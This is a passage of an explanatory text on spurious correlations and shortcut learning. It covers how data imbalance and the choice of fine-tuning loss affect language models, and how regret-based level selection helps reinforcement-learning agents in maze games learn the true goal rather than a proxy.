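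Even a larger majority group can sometimes reduce a network's reliance on the shortcut. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) attributes this to saturation. Once the network fits the majority through the shortcut, those examples add little to the gradient, so the minority's share rises. In capable models, this can be enough to overcome the preference for the shortcut. The minority's share also rises on the four-point data, but there a larger majority always raises the limit of the spurious weight.

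A 2025 comparison tested how the strength of a spurious correlation affects language models trained with DPO, supervised fine-tuning (which imitates good answers) or KTO (which learns from single answers marked as good or bad). It set the correlation at 10% or 90% in tasks involving mathematics, instructions with constraints, and questions about documents. The models often but not always did worse with the stronger correlation. DPO and KTO were relatively robust in mathematics, while supervised fine-tuning did better on complex tasks with a lot of context. A designer therefore can't count on any one of these losses to avoid spurious features across tasks.

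### How rare the exceptions can be in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the minority group consists of levels in which the true goal and the proxy require different behavior. In CoinRun, a 2% share of such levels was enough to make agents go for the coin far more reliably. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share from 0.001% to 10% in three maze games to find out when an agent starts to pursue the proxy.

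In the first game, a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese usually lies on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys and earns reward for opening chests with them. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is worth collecting, but the test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests.

The standard training method, domain randomization, draws levels at random from a fixed distribution. The alternative is to train on the levels where the agent's regret is highest. Regret is the difference between the best possible return on a level and the agent's return. An agent that heads for the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it isn't, so selecting high-regret levels finds those that distinguish reaching the cheese from reaching the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training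 gets within ε of the lowest achievable worst-case regret, the agent's average return is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the levels. Domain randomization has no such guarantee when the distinguishing levels are rare.

The experiments used two regret-based methods. Prioritized level replay stores high-regret levels and trains agents on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes edited copies of those levels. The table shows the approximate share of distinguishing levels that was enough for agents to learn the true goal.

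| Game | Domain randomization | ACCEL, with regret calculated exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | 10% | 0.001%, the smallest share above zero that they tested |
| Cheese on a dish | 1% | 0.001% |
| Keys and chests | 10% | 0.001% |

The 2% that worked in CoinRun would have been too little in two of these games. Much longer training made domain randomization only slightly more robust in the dish game. Extra training also helped only slowly on the four-point data, but reinforcement learning may be slow for other reasons.

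Calculating regret exactly requires a program that solves each level, which is rarely available outside simple games. The researchers therefore also used the agent's highest return so far on a level as an estimate of the best possible return. With this estimate, both regret-based methods still learned the true goal in the corner game at a share of 1%, where domain randomization failed. But in the game with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization. An agent seldom gets a high return by chance on a level with few chests, so the estimate was too low on the levels that mattered.

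When training started with no distinguishing levels, the regret-based methods failed too, unless ACCEL's edits could create such levels. The reward also has to be correct on those levels. If it is wrong in rare situations, a search for high regret can select those situations for extra training and teach the agent the designer's mistake.
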